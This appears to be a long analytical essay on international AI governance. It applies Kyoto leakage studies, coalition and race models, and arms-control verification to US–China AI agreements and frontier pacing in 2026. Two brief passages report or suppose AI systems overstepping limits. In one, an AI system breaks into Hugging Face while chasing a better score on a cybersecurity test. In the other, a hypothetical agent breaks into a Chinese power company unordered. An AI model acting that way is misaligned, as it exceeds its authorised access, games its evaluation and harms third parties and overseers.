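The 7 per cent estimate is fragile. In the draft version, *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2011), it disappears without the eight ex-communist countries, and the other members' footprints are about 12 per cent higher than they would have been without Kyoto limits. Court membership by itself predicted Kyoto limits only weakly, so the method relies heavily on population growth. China also complicates the estimate because it joined the WTO at about the time most members were ratifying Kyoto, and its exports then grew fast. The pattern held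 when Aichele and Felbermayr dropped China from the comparison, but Chinese goods still counted in other countries' imports.

In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, Aichele and Felbermayr tracked trade between pairs of countries in 12 industries, so they could control for anything that affected all of a country's trade alike in a given year, such as a recession. When a country with a Kyoto limit imported goods from a country without one, the imports contained about 8 per cent more carbon than they would have without the importer's limit. This increase is not a leakage rate, because it isn't measured against members' emissions cuts at home. The effect was clear in at least five industries, including metals and paper, but not in textiles or wood products.

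Other economists disagree about how much Kyoto reduced emissions, and so about how much could have leaked. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, found that only nine of the 36 countries that fully participated exceeded their limits at home between 2008 and 2012, and those nine complied by using the treaty's trading mechanisms. But compliance doesn't prove that the treaty reduced emissions, because a country with a loose limit could comply without cutting them. Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, compared major emitters with a weighted mix of places that had no limit, and found very little evidence of a reduction. Maamoun (2019) applied a related method to the industrialised countries together and found a reduction. The amount of leakage under Kyoto is therefore uncertain,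 though both of Aichele and Felbermayr's studies found evidence of it.

### Ships that choose their own rules

A shipowner can change the rules that apply to a ship by registering it in another country, which is much quicker than moving a steelworks. The country whose flag a merchant ship flies is mainly responsible for its safety and working conditions. Panama, Liberia and several other countries run open registries, which accept ships from owners anywhere in return for fees. This lets owners choose a country with low taxes and lax inspections. Critics call the flags of these registries "flags of convenience".

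In March 1978 a Liberian-flagged tanker, the *Amoco Cadiz*, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. European governments could not change Liberia's rules, but they controlled their own ports. Fourteen maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control in 1982. The authorities inspect foreign ships, share the results and detain dangerous vessels until the owners repair them. They inspect a ship just as strictly if its flag state has not joined a safety treaty. They also rank flags by their record and inspect ships from the worst ones more often. Owners who use a poorly ranked flag therefore lose time and money, and several large open registries, including Liberia's, have since ranked among the better performers.

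Port inspections reduced the effect of the membership gap without any new countries joining the treaty, because most ships eventually call at a port in a strict country. Inspections do little about ships that can avoid those ports, such as the old tankers that carry sanctioned oil under obscure or false flags.

Access to a large market can give governments leverage over AI companies, much as access to ports gives them leverage over ships. The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based, so a firm cannot escape it by moving its headquarters. The Act is a much weaker check on somebody abroad who downloads a model and uses it to defraud Europeans, because that person does not need access to the EU market.

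### Why wide membership is hard to sustain

Countries often do better by staying outside a treaty than by joining it, even when they want it to succeed. Barrett (1998) explains why with a simple model in *A Theory of International Cooperation*. In the model, identical countries face a shared danger. Acting against it lowers a country's payoff by 10 but raises every country's payoff, including its own, by 3. A country that acts alone loses 7, so none will act alone. If a group acts together, each member gets 3 for every country in the group, minus 10.

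| Members | Each member's result if they all act | Each outsider's result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |

With three members, each would lose 1 by acting, so none of them acts and everyone gets 0. With four, each gains 2, so they all act. None of the four will leave, because the other three would then stop acting and the country that left would get 0 instead of 2. A fifth member would leave, because it gets 5 inside the treaty, but if it left, the other four would still gain from acting and it would get 12 without acting itself.

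The stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Here that is 10 ÷ 3, so four, regardless of how many countries there are in the world. If all 200 countries acted, each would gain 590. With only four members, each member gains 2 and each of the other 196 countries gains 12.

A treaty can have more members if acting costs more or brings less benefit, but there is then less to gain from it. With a cost of 149 and a benefit of 1, all countries in a world of 150 would join, but each would gain only 1. Barrett concludes that states are least able to sustain cooperation when they need it most.

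This version of Barrett's model assumes that every member keeps its promises, yet the treaty stays small because nothing obliges a country to join. Repeated dealings don't solve this problem. The members could threaten to stop acting whenever someone defects, but once there are many of them, carrying out the threat would hurt them more than tolerating the defector, so nobody would believe it. However, Barrett points out that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer deterred countries from staying out by restricting trade with non-members, whereas Kyoto had no such deterrent.

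Costs can also change, for example when one country's investment makes the technology cheaper for others. Karp and Simon, two economists at Berkeley, calculate how far costs would have to fall to support a coalition of any given size.

The countries in Barrett's model are identical, but real countries differ enormously in their ability to develop AI. Most governments could promise not to train a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) without giving anything up, because nobody in their country can train one. Their promise would add little to anyone's safety. The free-rider problem concerns the few states that would have to give something up. If only two such states exist, and both would gain from joint restraint, neither can free-ride for long, because the arrangement would end if it left. This assumes that each can see what the other is doing, which is far from certain with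 AI.

### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

The United Nations advisory body measured participation by sampling seven initiatives from outside the UN:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
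- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- a declaration by ministers in Seoul (2024)

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States belonged to all seven, and 118 countries belonged to none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in its Western group.

The choice of sample explains part of the contrast. It includes a statement by the G7, so no country outside the G7 could have belonged to all seven initiatives. It also leaves out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, which are open to, or were adopted by, nearly every state. The count therefore shows which countries belong to the selective initiatives, most of which are led by rich countries, but is a poor guide to which countries have endorsed any AI principles.

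The figure of 118 countries is also out of date as a measure of who takes part in discussions. The UN's scientific panel repeated it in July 2026, for countries "not engaged in major AI governance discussions", but that same month the UN held its dialogue in Geneva, which Tanner and colleagues describe as the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states. Inclusion in a forum is a modest gain, however. The panel noted that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and that even most rich governments lack the technical staff to keep up.

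### What the security exemptions leave out

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced a binding convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In mid-2026 the Council counted 21 signatories, including all the G7 members, but only the EU had ratified the convention. It needs five ratifications, three of them from Council member states, to enter into force, according to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

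Even then, it will leave out much of what governments do with AI. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely and lets members exempt activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. The rules cover public authorities and companies working for them, but each government may choose how to address the risks from other companies. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, thought the national security exemption diluted the treaty, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. The exemption probably also made it easier for governments to sign, so the treaty may have gained signatories by covering fewer of their activities.

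The EU AI Act similarly exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by state agencies or private contractors. The Act does apply if a police force later uses such a system for ordinary law enforcement. A government that wants to avoid the Act therefore has an incentive to claim a national security purpose, and outsiders may find that claim hard to check.

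Kemp and colleagues named three issue gaps in 2019. Lawmakers have since narrowed two of them, mainly in Europe.

| Gap in the 2019 list | Rules that now address it | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled surveillance | The EU AI Act bans collecting face images indiscriminately to build recognition databases, and limits live facial recognition by police | Intelligence and military use, and most countries outside Europe |
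| Cyberwarfare | General international law, and voluntary UN norms such as not attacking critical infrastructure in peacetime | Any binding limit specific to AI |
| AI in decision-making | EU law restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects and sets duties for AI in areas such as hiring and credit | Countries without comparable laws, and security agencies |

The gap in automated decision-making is the closest to being closed, at least in Europe. The gap in cyberwarfare is almost as wide as in 2019, since both the convention and the AI Act exclude cyberwarfare where it is a matter of defence. Surveillance falls between the two, because European rules constrain the police more than they constrain the agencies that do the most secretive work.

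### Which countries a rule has to cover

The advisory body's claim that rules must span the globe is too strong for training frontier AI, because few places have enough computing power to do it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) estimates that only 10 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers lies outside the United States and China. A few suppliers also dominate the chip industry, each with at least 80 per cent of its market. ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes the leading chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs them.

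An agreement between the United States and China could therefore cover most frontier training. Leakage would be easier to contain than in cement or shipping, because a developer that moved to a third country would still need chips from the same few suppliers, whose governments could block the exports.

The panel's estimate of the American share, 75 per cent, matches the figure in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). That paper's dataset ends in March 2025 and, like any such dataset, omits systems that governments or companies have kept secret. The performance of AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, according to the same study. At that pace, today's leading machine would have a sixteenth of the new leader's performance in three years, and many more countries might own one like it. If a certain level of capability is dangerous no matter who reaches it, an agreement will have to bind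 more and more countries.

An agreement that needs only a few states is still hard to reach if those states are unwilling. Chatham House judges that neither of the two main powers, the United States and China, would currently accept an enforceable agreement. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numerical values a model learns in training.

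Misuse is much harder for a few states to control. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can then run those models without the developers' knowledge. The United Nations panel finds that developers of these open-weight models can do almost nothing to prevent misuse, since others can retrain the models for malicious purposes. A fraudster needs only an ordinary computer or a rented server, and can work from any country where the police are unlikely to act.

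Governments have more influence over an open-weight model before its release than after. Far fewer countries have a developer able to produce a dangerous open-weight model than have people able to misuse one, so an agreement on what to test before publication could start with a fairly small group of countries. But it would have to include every country with such a developer. If one of these countries stayed out and its companies published a comparable model, criminals everywhere could use that model instead, and nobody could recall it.

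Rules against misuse need to reach nearly every country, but signatures alone would achieve little, because a government can sign a treaty on AI-enabled fraud and still have nobody able to investigate a case. The panel considers poorer countries especially vulnerable because they have fewer defences. It also reports that models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English, and that safeguards may not suit local habits, such as the use of mobile money in East Africa. If only the countries that produce AI joined an agreement, they would probably learn of such failures late.

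## Cooperation over competition: why rivals race and what an agreement must change

An agreement between the United States and China could cover most frontier training, but each fears that the other would use any pause to get ahead. Rival companies have the same fear. Joint projects of the kind Kemp and colleagues proposed would not remove that fear. To slow a race, an agreement has to change what each side gains by rushing or what it knows about the other.

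### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple model of such a race, which later researchers have extended. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability, which is a matter of luck, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is:

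score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That team's safety level is also the probability that the AI works as intended. If a team with a safety level of 0.7 wins, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that would be equally bad for everyone.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. The value of losing to a successful rival depends on enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

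Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others do. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose the same level:

safety = range of capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams), up to a maximum of 1

The range of capability measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. With a range of 2, the gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. For that range, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

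| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams raises the risk because a team that dreads losing will give up more safety to win. Adding teams usually raises the risk too. When many teams compete, each is unlikely to win and so unlikely to suffer from its own carelessness, but it still gains speed by neglecting safety.

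The risk also depends on what teams know about capability. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, so a leader with a close rival takes large risks. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take large risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, so adding teams can reduce the risk if skill matters enough.

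Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by sharing technology and agreeing on common aims, and reducing the number of teams by encouraging them to merge. A joint laboratory like the one Kemp and colleagues wanted could do both, but only if it replaced competing projects. Adding it alongside them would increase the number of teams.

### What rivals know about each other

In this first model the highest score always wins, whereas real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore gave the weaker of two states some chance of winning. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory very likely:

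chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−decisiveness × lead in score))

A state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 60 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 2 and 98 per cent if it is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by more.

Decisiveness also determines whether openness about capabilities helps. When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but drop their precautions if they are closely matched. In one set of simulations, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than secrecy when decisiveness was below 6 and more dangerous when it was above 6.

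Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately concluded that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly to catch up. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information can also speed up a race. The United States learned from the launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 that it had a close rival, and sped up its own satellite programme. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because both races also had other causes.

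One of their extensions, in which the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, probably fits AI better than the basic model, because AI developers test and release models throughout the race and can do harm even if they eventually lose. In this extension, both states invest less in safety because each bears less of the consequences of its own choice.

These results suggest that more openness does not always calm AI rivals. Publishing capabilities could make things worse late in a close race. But the model does not include agreements, and Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that information can have a different effect when states can make their restraint depend on each other's behaviour.

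### A race in numbers

Suppose Anna and Ben run rival AI laboratories. The winner of their race gets a payoff of 100 and the loser gets 40, but both get 0 if there is a disaster.

| | Chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **Both are careful** | 50% each | 10% |
| **Only one rushes** | 90% for the one who rushes | 30% |
| **Both rush** | 50% each | 40% |

If both are careful, each can expect 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40) = 63. If Anna rushes alone, she can expect 0.7 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40) = 65.8, while Ben can expect 32.2. Anna's result comes first in each cell below.

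| | Ben is careful | Ben rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna is careful** | 63, 63 | 32.2, 65.8 |
| **Anna rushes** | 65.8, 32.2 | 42, 42 |

Anna does better by rushing, whether Ben is careful (65.8 against 63) or rushes (42 against 32.2). The same is true of Ben, so they both rush and get 42 each, with a 40 per cent chance of disaster. Each would get 63 if both were careful. Good intentions will not solve this cooperation problem.

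Now suppose that they make a binding promise that the winner will pay the loser 10. Winning is then worth 90 and losing 50.

| | Ben is careful | Ben rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna is careful** | 63, 63 | 37.8, 60.2 |
| **Anna rushes** | 60.2, 37.8 | 42, 42 |

The payment has turned a cooperation problem into an assurance problem. Anna now prefers to be careful if she expects Ben to be careful, since 63 is more than 60.2, but she will still rush if she expects him to rush.

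With a larger payment, the rivals no longer need confidence in each other. Each extra unit takes 0.56 from someone who rushes alone and gives the same amount to someone who is careful alone. Rushing alone stops being attractive once the payment exceeds 5, and above 17.5, care is the best choice whatever the rival does. Winning would still be better than losing, because with a payment of 20 the winner keeps 80 and the loser ends up with 60.

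Beliefs about danger matter as much as money. If Anna and Ben thought the risk when only one of them rushed was 34 per cent instead of 30, rushing alone would be worth about 62, and they would have an assurance problem even without any payment. Roussel and colleagues' model works in much the same way. Shared evidence about risk could therefore achieve some of what a treaty would.

The example's weak point is its assumption that the agreement is binding. If powerful AI gave Anna a large economic or military advantage, Ben would have no way to make her pay. Benefits transferred during the race are harder to take back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a similar, self-enforcing pact, in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. But when the rewards of being first are high, such a pact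 is possible only if the gap between the two states falls within a certain range.

### Why states refuse inspections

Anna and Ben could also change their situation by watching each other. If Ben notices that Anna is rushing in time to rush as well, she gets 42 instead of 65.8. Even a 12 per cent chance of this makes her prefer care, provided she expects Ben to be careful too. If such imperfect monitoring can still help, it is strange that states so seldom limit their weapons.

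*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why rivals seldom agree to limit their arms. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and rivals could often have kept the same balance of power for less. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors in.

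Their explanation is that inspections reveal more than cheating. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. An agreement therefore has to meet two conditions:

- Inspection must be strong enough that a cheat would probably get caught.
- It must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would do better to break the agreement and use what it has learned.

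If no level of inspection meets both, there is no deal. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible when the information is harmless, however great the temptation to cheat, and monitoring never has to be perfect.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their most striking case. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, though it planned to revive them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed UN inspectors. The security office that hid the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so proving that they had stopped would have meant opening that office and his palaces to inspection. At the time, the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

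A government that dislikes an agreement can also use fear of spying as an excuse, so public complaints about inspectors are weak evidence of real fear. The Iraqi evidence is stronger because captured recordings show Saddam's officials discussing the danger in private. Coe and Vaynman find the same tension between transparency and security in great-power talks between the world wars and during the Cold War. Together, the three rivalries account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

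They suggest three things that could ease it. A neutral inspector could report only whether a state had complied, though both sides would have to trust it to be impartial and to keep out spies. Better satellites and sensors could make on-site inspections unnecessary. Open societies are easier to check from outside, so two of them should reach agreement more easily than two closed ones.

### What an AI agreement would have to verify

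*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this reasoning to a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing power and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to stop, so this is a weaker agreement than a limit on capability, but each would get warning of what the other was doing.

To rely on such an agreement, a government would need to establish several facts about its rival, but the evidence for each could also reveal information the rival wants to keep secret.

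| What a government needs to establish | Possible evidence | What the evidence might expose |
|---|---|---|
| The rival has declared its advanced chips | Inventories, and records of each chip's movements from factory to data centre | How fast the rival could expand its computing power, and where it is short |
| Declared data centres run only what the rival has declared | Tamper-evident logs, network traffic and details of the training work | How a leading developer trains its models, and which sites serve the military |
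| The rival has no large hidden data centre | Satellite and infrared images, whistleblowers and visits to suspect sites | Unrelated secrets at the sites that inspectors visit |
| The rival has not split a large run among many small sites | Chip records and whistleblowers | The business of firms that have nothing to do with the run |

Large data centres are fairly easy to find because they need a lot of electricity and cooling, but small ones are harder to find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many smaller sites, which makes inspections less useful. It predicts that whistleblowers and chip records will remain effective.

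Finding a facility is easier than telling whether the work inside it is permitted. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* that limits on a technology depend on how easily outsiders can distinguish its military and civilian uses, and on how deeply it is integrated into military and civilian life. Missile silos are distinctive and separate from the economy, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places AI data centres between the two because they are conspicuous but one site may serve commercial customers, scientists and intelligence agencies.

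Inspectors may also discover a forbidden training run too late. If the developer has already trained and copied the model, the other side learns only that it has fallen behind. Daley therefore wants checks during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that both sides have agreed on beforehand.

Computing power is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing, and models can gain abilities by using more computing when they answer questions, so the threshold would need regular revision. Chip records also show the size of a project but not how carefully the developer runs it, and the rivals in Armstrong and colleagues' model compete by taking fewer safety precautions. Inspectors would need to see much more of a laboratory's work to verify a promise to test thoroughly than to verify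 a promise to stay below a certain size.

Engineers hope that specialised hardware could use cryptography to certify that a data centre had followed the rules without disclosing what it had trained. Daley calls it conjecture whether such protection would hold against a government. A series of harmless-looking reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and a rival could store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. If a state restricts access because it fears this, the other side will have more doubts and ask for more access, which increases the fear.

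No measurement can determine how much doubt about compliance is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical calculation.

### The case for competing

Many people would not want an agreement even if it were easy to check. They argue that competition brings useful AI sooner and that delay harms the people this AI would have helped. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) gives better treatments for major diseases as his reason for entering the field. Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer. He favours slowing down somewhat but regards a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

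A limit on the most powerful new models would not hold back every benefit, because companies could still compete to apply existing models. It might delay some of the largest benefits, if those require more capable models. How much delay is worthwhile depends on how much the limit reduces risk. In the example, Anna and Ben cut the chance of disaster from 40 to 10 per cent if both are careful. If the chance were 10 per cent either way, they would gain nothing by agreeing to be careful.

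A second argument is that an autocratic government might win. Amodei gives this as a reason against pausing, in a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Eli Lifland, 2026). Suppose that Anna and Ben each think the other's victory is as bad as a disaster, so that losing is worth 0 instead of 40. Each gets 45 if both are careful and 30 if both rush. They still gain if both are careful, but rushing alone is worth 63 and is far more tempting than before. A payment of 10 no longer helps. Even someone sure that the rival would be careful would need more than 32 to make care worthwhile.

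Fear of an autocratic winner is thus a good reason to insist on stronger guarantees, but it doesn't make racing safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies mind a disaster less than democracies do, and find that a democracy then takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

American officials also argue that keeping a lead is a form of safety. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use for hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The race models partly support this. In the public-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard that is not very capable will not use a risky technology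 unless it catches up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accepts that international cooperation may be unnecessary if the United States keeps its lead through strong chip export controls and very good protection of its models.

A lead in AI makes the world safer only if the leader uses it for safety work, and the American lead over China may be too short. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models and rarely more than a few months apart from one another (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If that is right, no realistic American lead is long enough. But if a few extra months were enough, the lead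 might suffice without China's agreement, provided that American companies didn't use the time to race each other.

Talk of a race may also help create one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2019 submission to the UN panel, argued that the language of winning makes rivals feel insecure and discourages dialogue even if nobody is racing. If that language starts a real race, developers have reason to neglect safety, and the winner could gain dangerous power. Khrushchev's false boast of a lead in missiles similarly provoked a real build-up.

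Milder language would not change the payoffs of companies and governments that have real reasons to fear their rivals, but it can keep them from exaggerating the stakes. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress can lead states to cut corners for no gain. Their example is less convincing now, because they described excitement about language models as hype when experts still thought human-level AI was decades away. By July 2026, employees of the leading companies were warning that AI research might soon be automated.

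### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

As a first step between the two governments, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026 that each side notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. He presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The American side kept its export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although they were the topic China had most consistently wanted to discuss.

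Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week. The White House then announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. China confirmed the plan. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

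Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By 10 November, Bessent expected the dialogue to go a little further, and wanted the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the military understanding.

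These steps barely affect the race. They do not limit the size or capability of the models either country may train, or require developers to test models or withhold unsafe ones. The published accounts describe no inspections or penalties.

The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company without being ordered to, a quick explanation might stop China from treating the break-in as an attack. But each government decides whether to call, and admitting an incident could embarrass it or reveal what its systems can do. Daley's proposed agreement would give much more reliable warning because it would not depend on governments choosing to report their own failures.

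The military understanding is more specific, but it doesn't define taking part. An officer takes part in the decision whether they approve a computer's list of targets in a few seconds or spend an hour checking it. Outsiders would also struggle to verify the promise, because a weapon that waits for human approval may look just like one that doesn't.

### Slowing down alone

Companies face the same pressures as countries. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. "Pacing" in this debate means controlling when developers may build AI above a given level of capability.

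Some companies have nevertheless slowed down without waiting for the others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to pause its training after an AI system broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to do better on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Such pauses did not satisfy Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who told Fortune (2026) that pacing had to be predictable, verifiable and common to all the leading developers.

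On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a longer delay of at least six weeks in the main training of Anthropic's next model, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are so close together.

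A six-week pause may be worthwhile if it makes the new model harder to steal and more reliable. But one company's pause probably does little to slow the whole field, because rivals only a few months apart can keep training during it.

Amodei also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days after training each new frontier model before using it for their own AI research, so that each generation could not immediately speed up the next. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. Both delays are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might add. They are short because researchers can keep using the previous frontier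 model, which is only slightly worse.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, judged the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where it is sensible to stop the car rather than just slow down.

OpenAI wants to pace development too, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Axios reported that by the end of July, Altman was saying developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare for new capabilities. Two close competitors publicly favoured some restraint, as the players in an assurance problem would, but they had not yet agreed on a common rule or a way to check each other.

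Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic had earlier acknowledged that a wider slowdown would require all the leading laboratories to take part and credible proof that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the company's call was genuine. The payoffs in the example suggest why sincerity is hard to judge from outside. A laboratory that prefers mutual restraint and one that would exploit it can both call for everyone to slow down, and both have reason to keep racing until the others agree.

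Lifland proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation could come first. A law would bind every American developer, so a careful company would no longer lose ground to its American competitors. The company would still face Chinese competitors, and the law could slow American companies only for as long as Congress was willing to let the US lead over China shrink.

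## Whether treaties work: pooled studies, and agreements on trade and tax

A law that slows AI companies in only one country leaves them exposed to foreign rivals, so proposals to slow the AI race usually call for an international agreement. Such an agreement is useful only if the governments that sign it act differently than they would have without it. Economists and political scientists have tried to measure this effect for treaties on other subjects, and they know the most about trade agreements.

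### Why good compliance proves little

A treaty's effect is the difference between what its members did and what they would have done without it. Researchers can't observe the latter, so they have to infer it from countries that stayed outside the treaty or from the members' own past. Either comparison can mislead, because outsiders may differ from members in ways that affect the outcome, and members may have changed for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

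Countries also choose which treaties to join, and this creates the selection effect that complicated the study of Kyoto's emission limits. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) compares the problem to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. Sick people would mostly take it and healthy people would mostly refuse, so a doctor who compared the health of the two groups would learn little about the drug. With treaties, the bias tends to make them look more effective than they are, because governments that already intend to behave well are the most eager to sign.

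Shallow promises cause a related error. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) challenged what they called the managerial school, a group of scholars that included the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes. These scholars had found that states keep most of their agreements with hardly any threat of punishment. They blamed breaches on vague wording, weak administration and changes beyond a government's control, and they recommended technical help, openness and better ways to settle disputes.

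Downs and his co-authors accepted the finding but disputed the lesson drawn from it. They describe a school board member who wants to know whether fewer rehearsals have harmed the district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at concerts and finds no more than in a district that kept its rehearsals. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose what to promise, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore mean only that the agreement required little that governments would not have done anyway. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent reported an understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Compliance with it could be perfect for years if neither government had ever planned to leave humans out.

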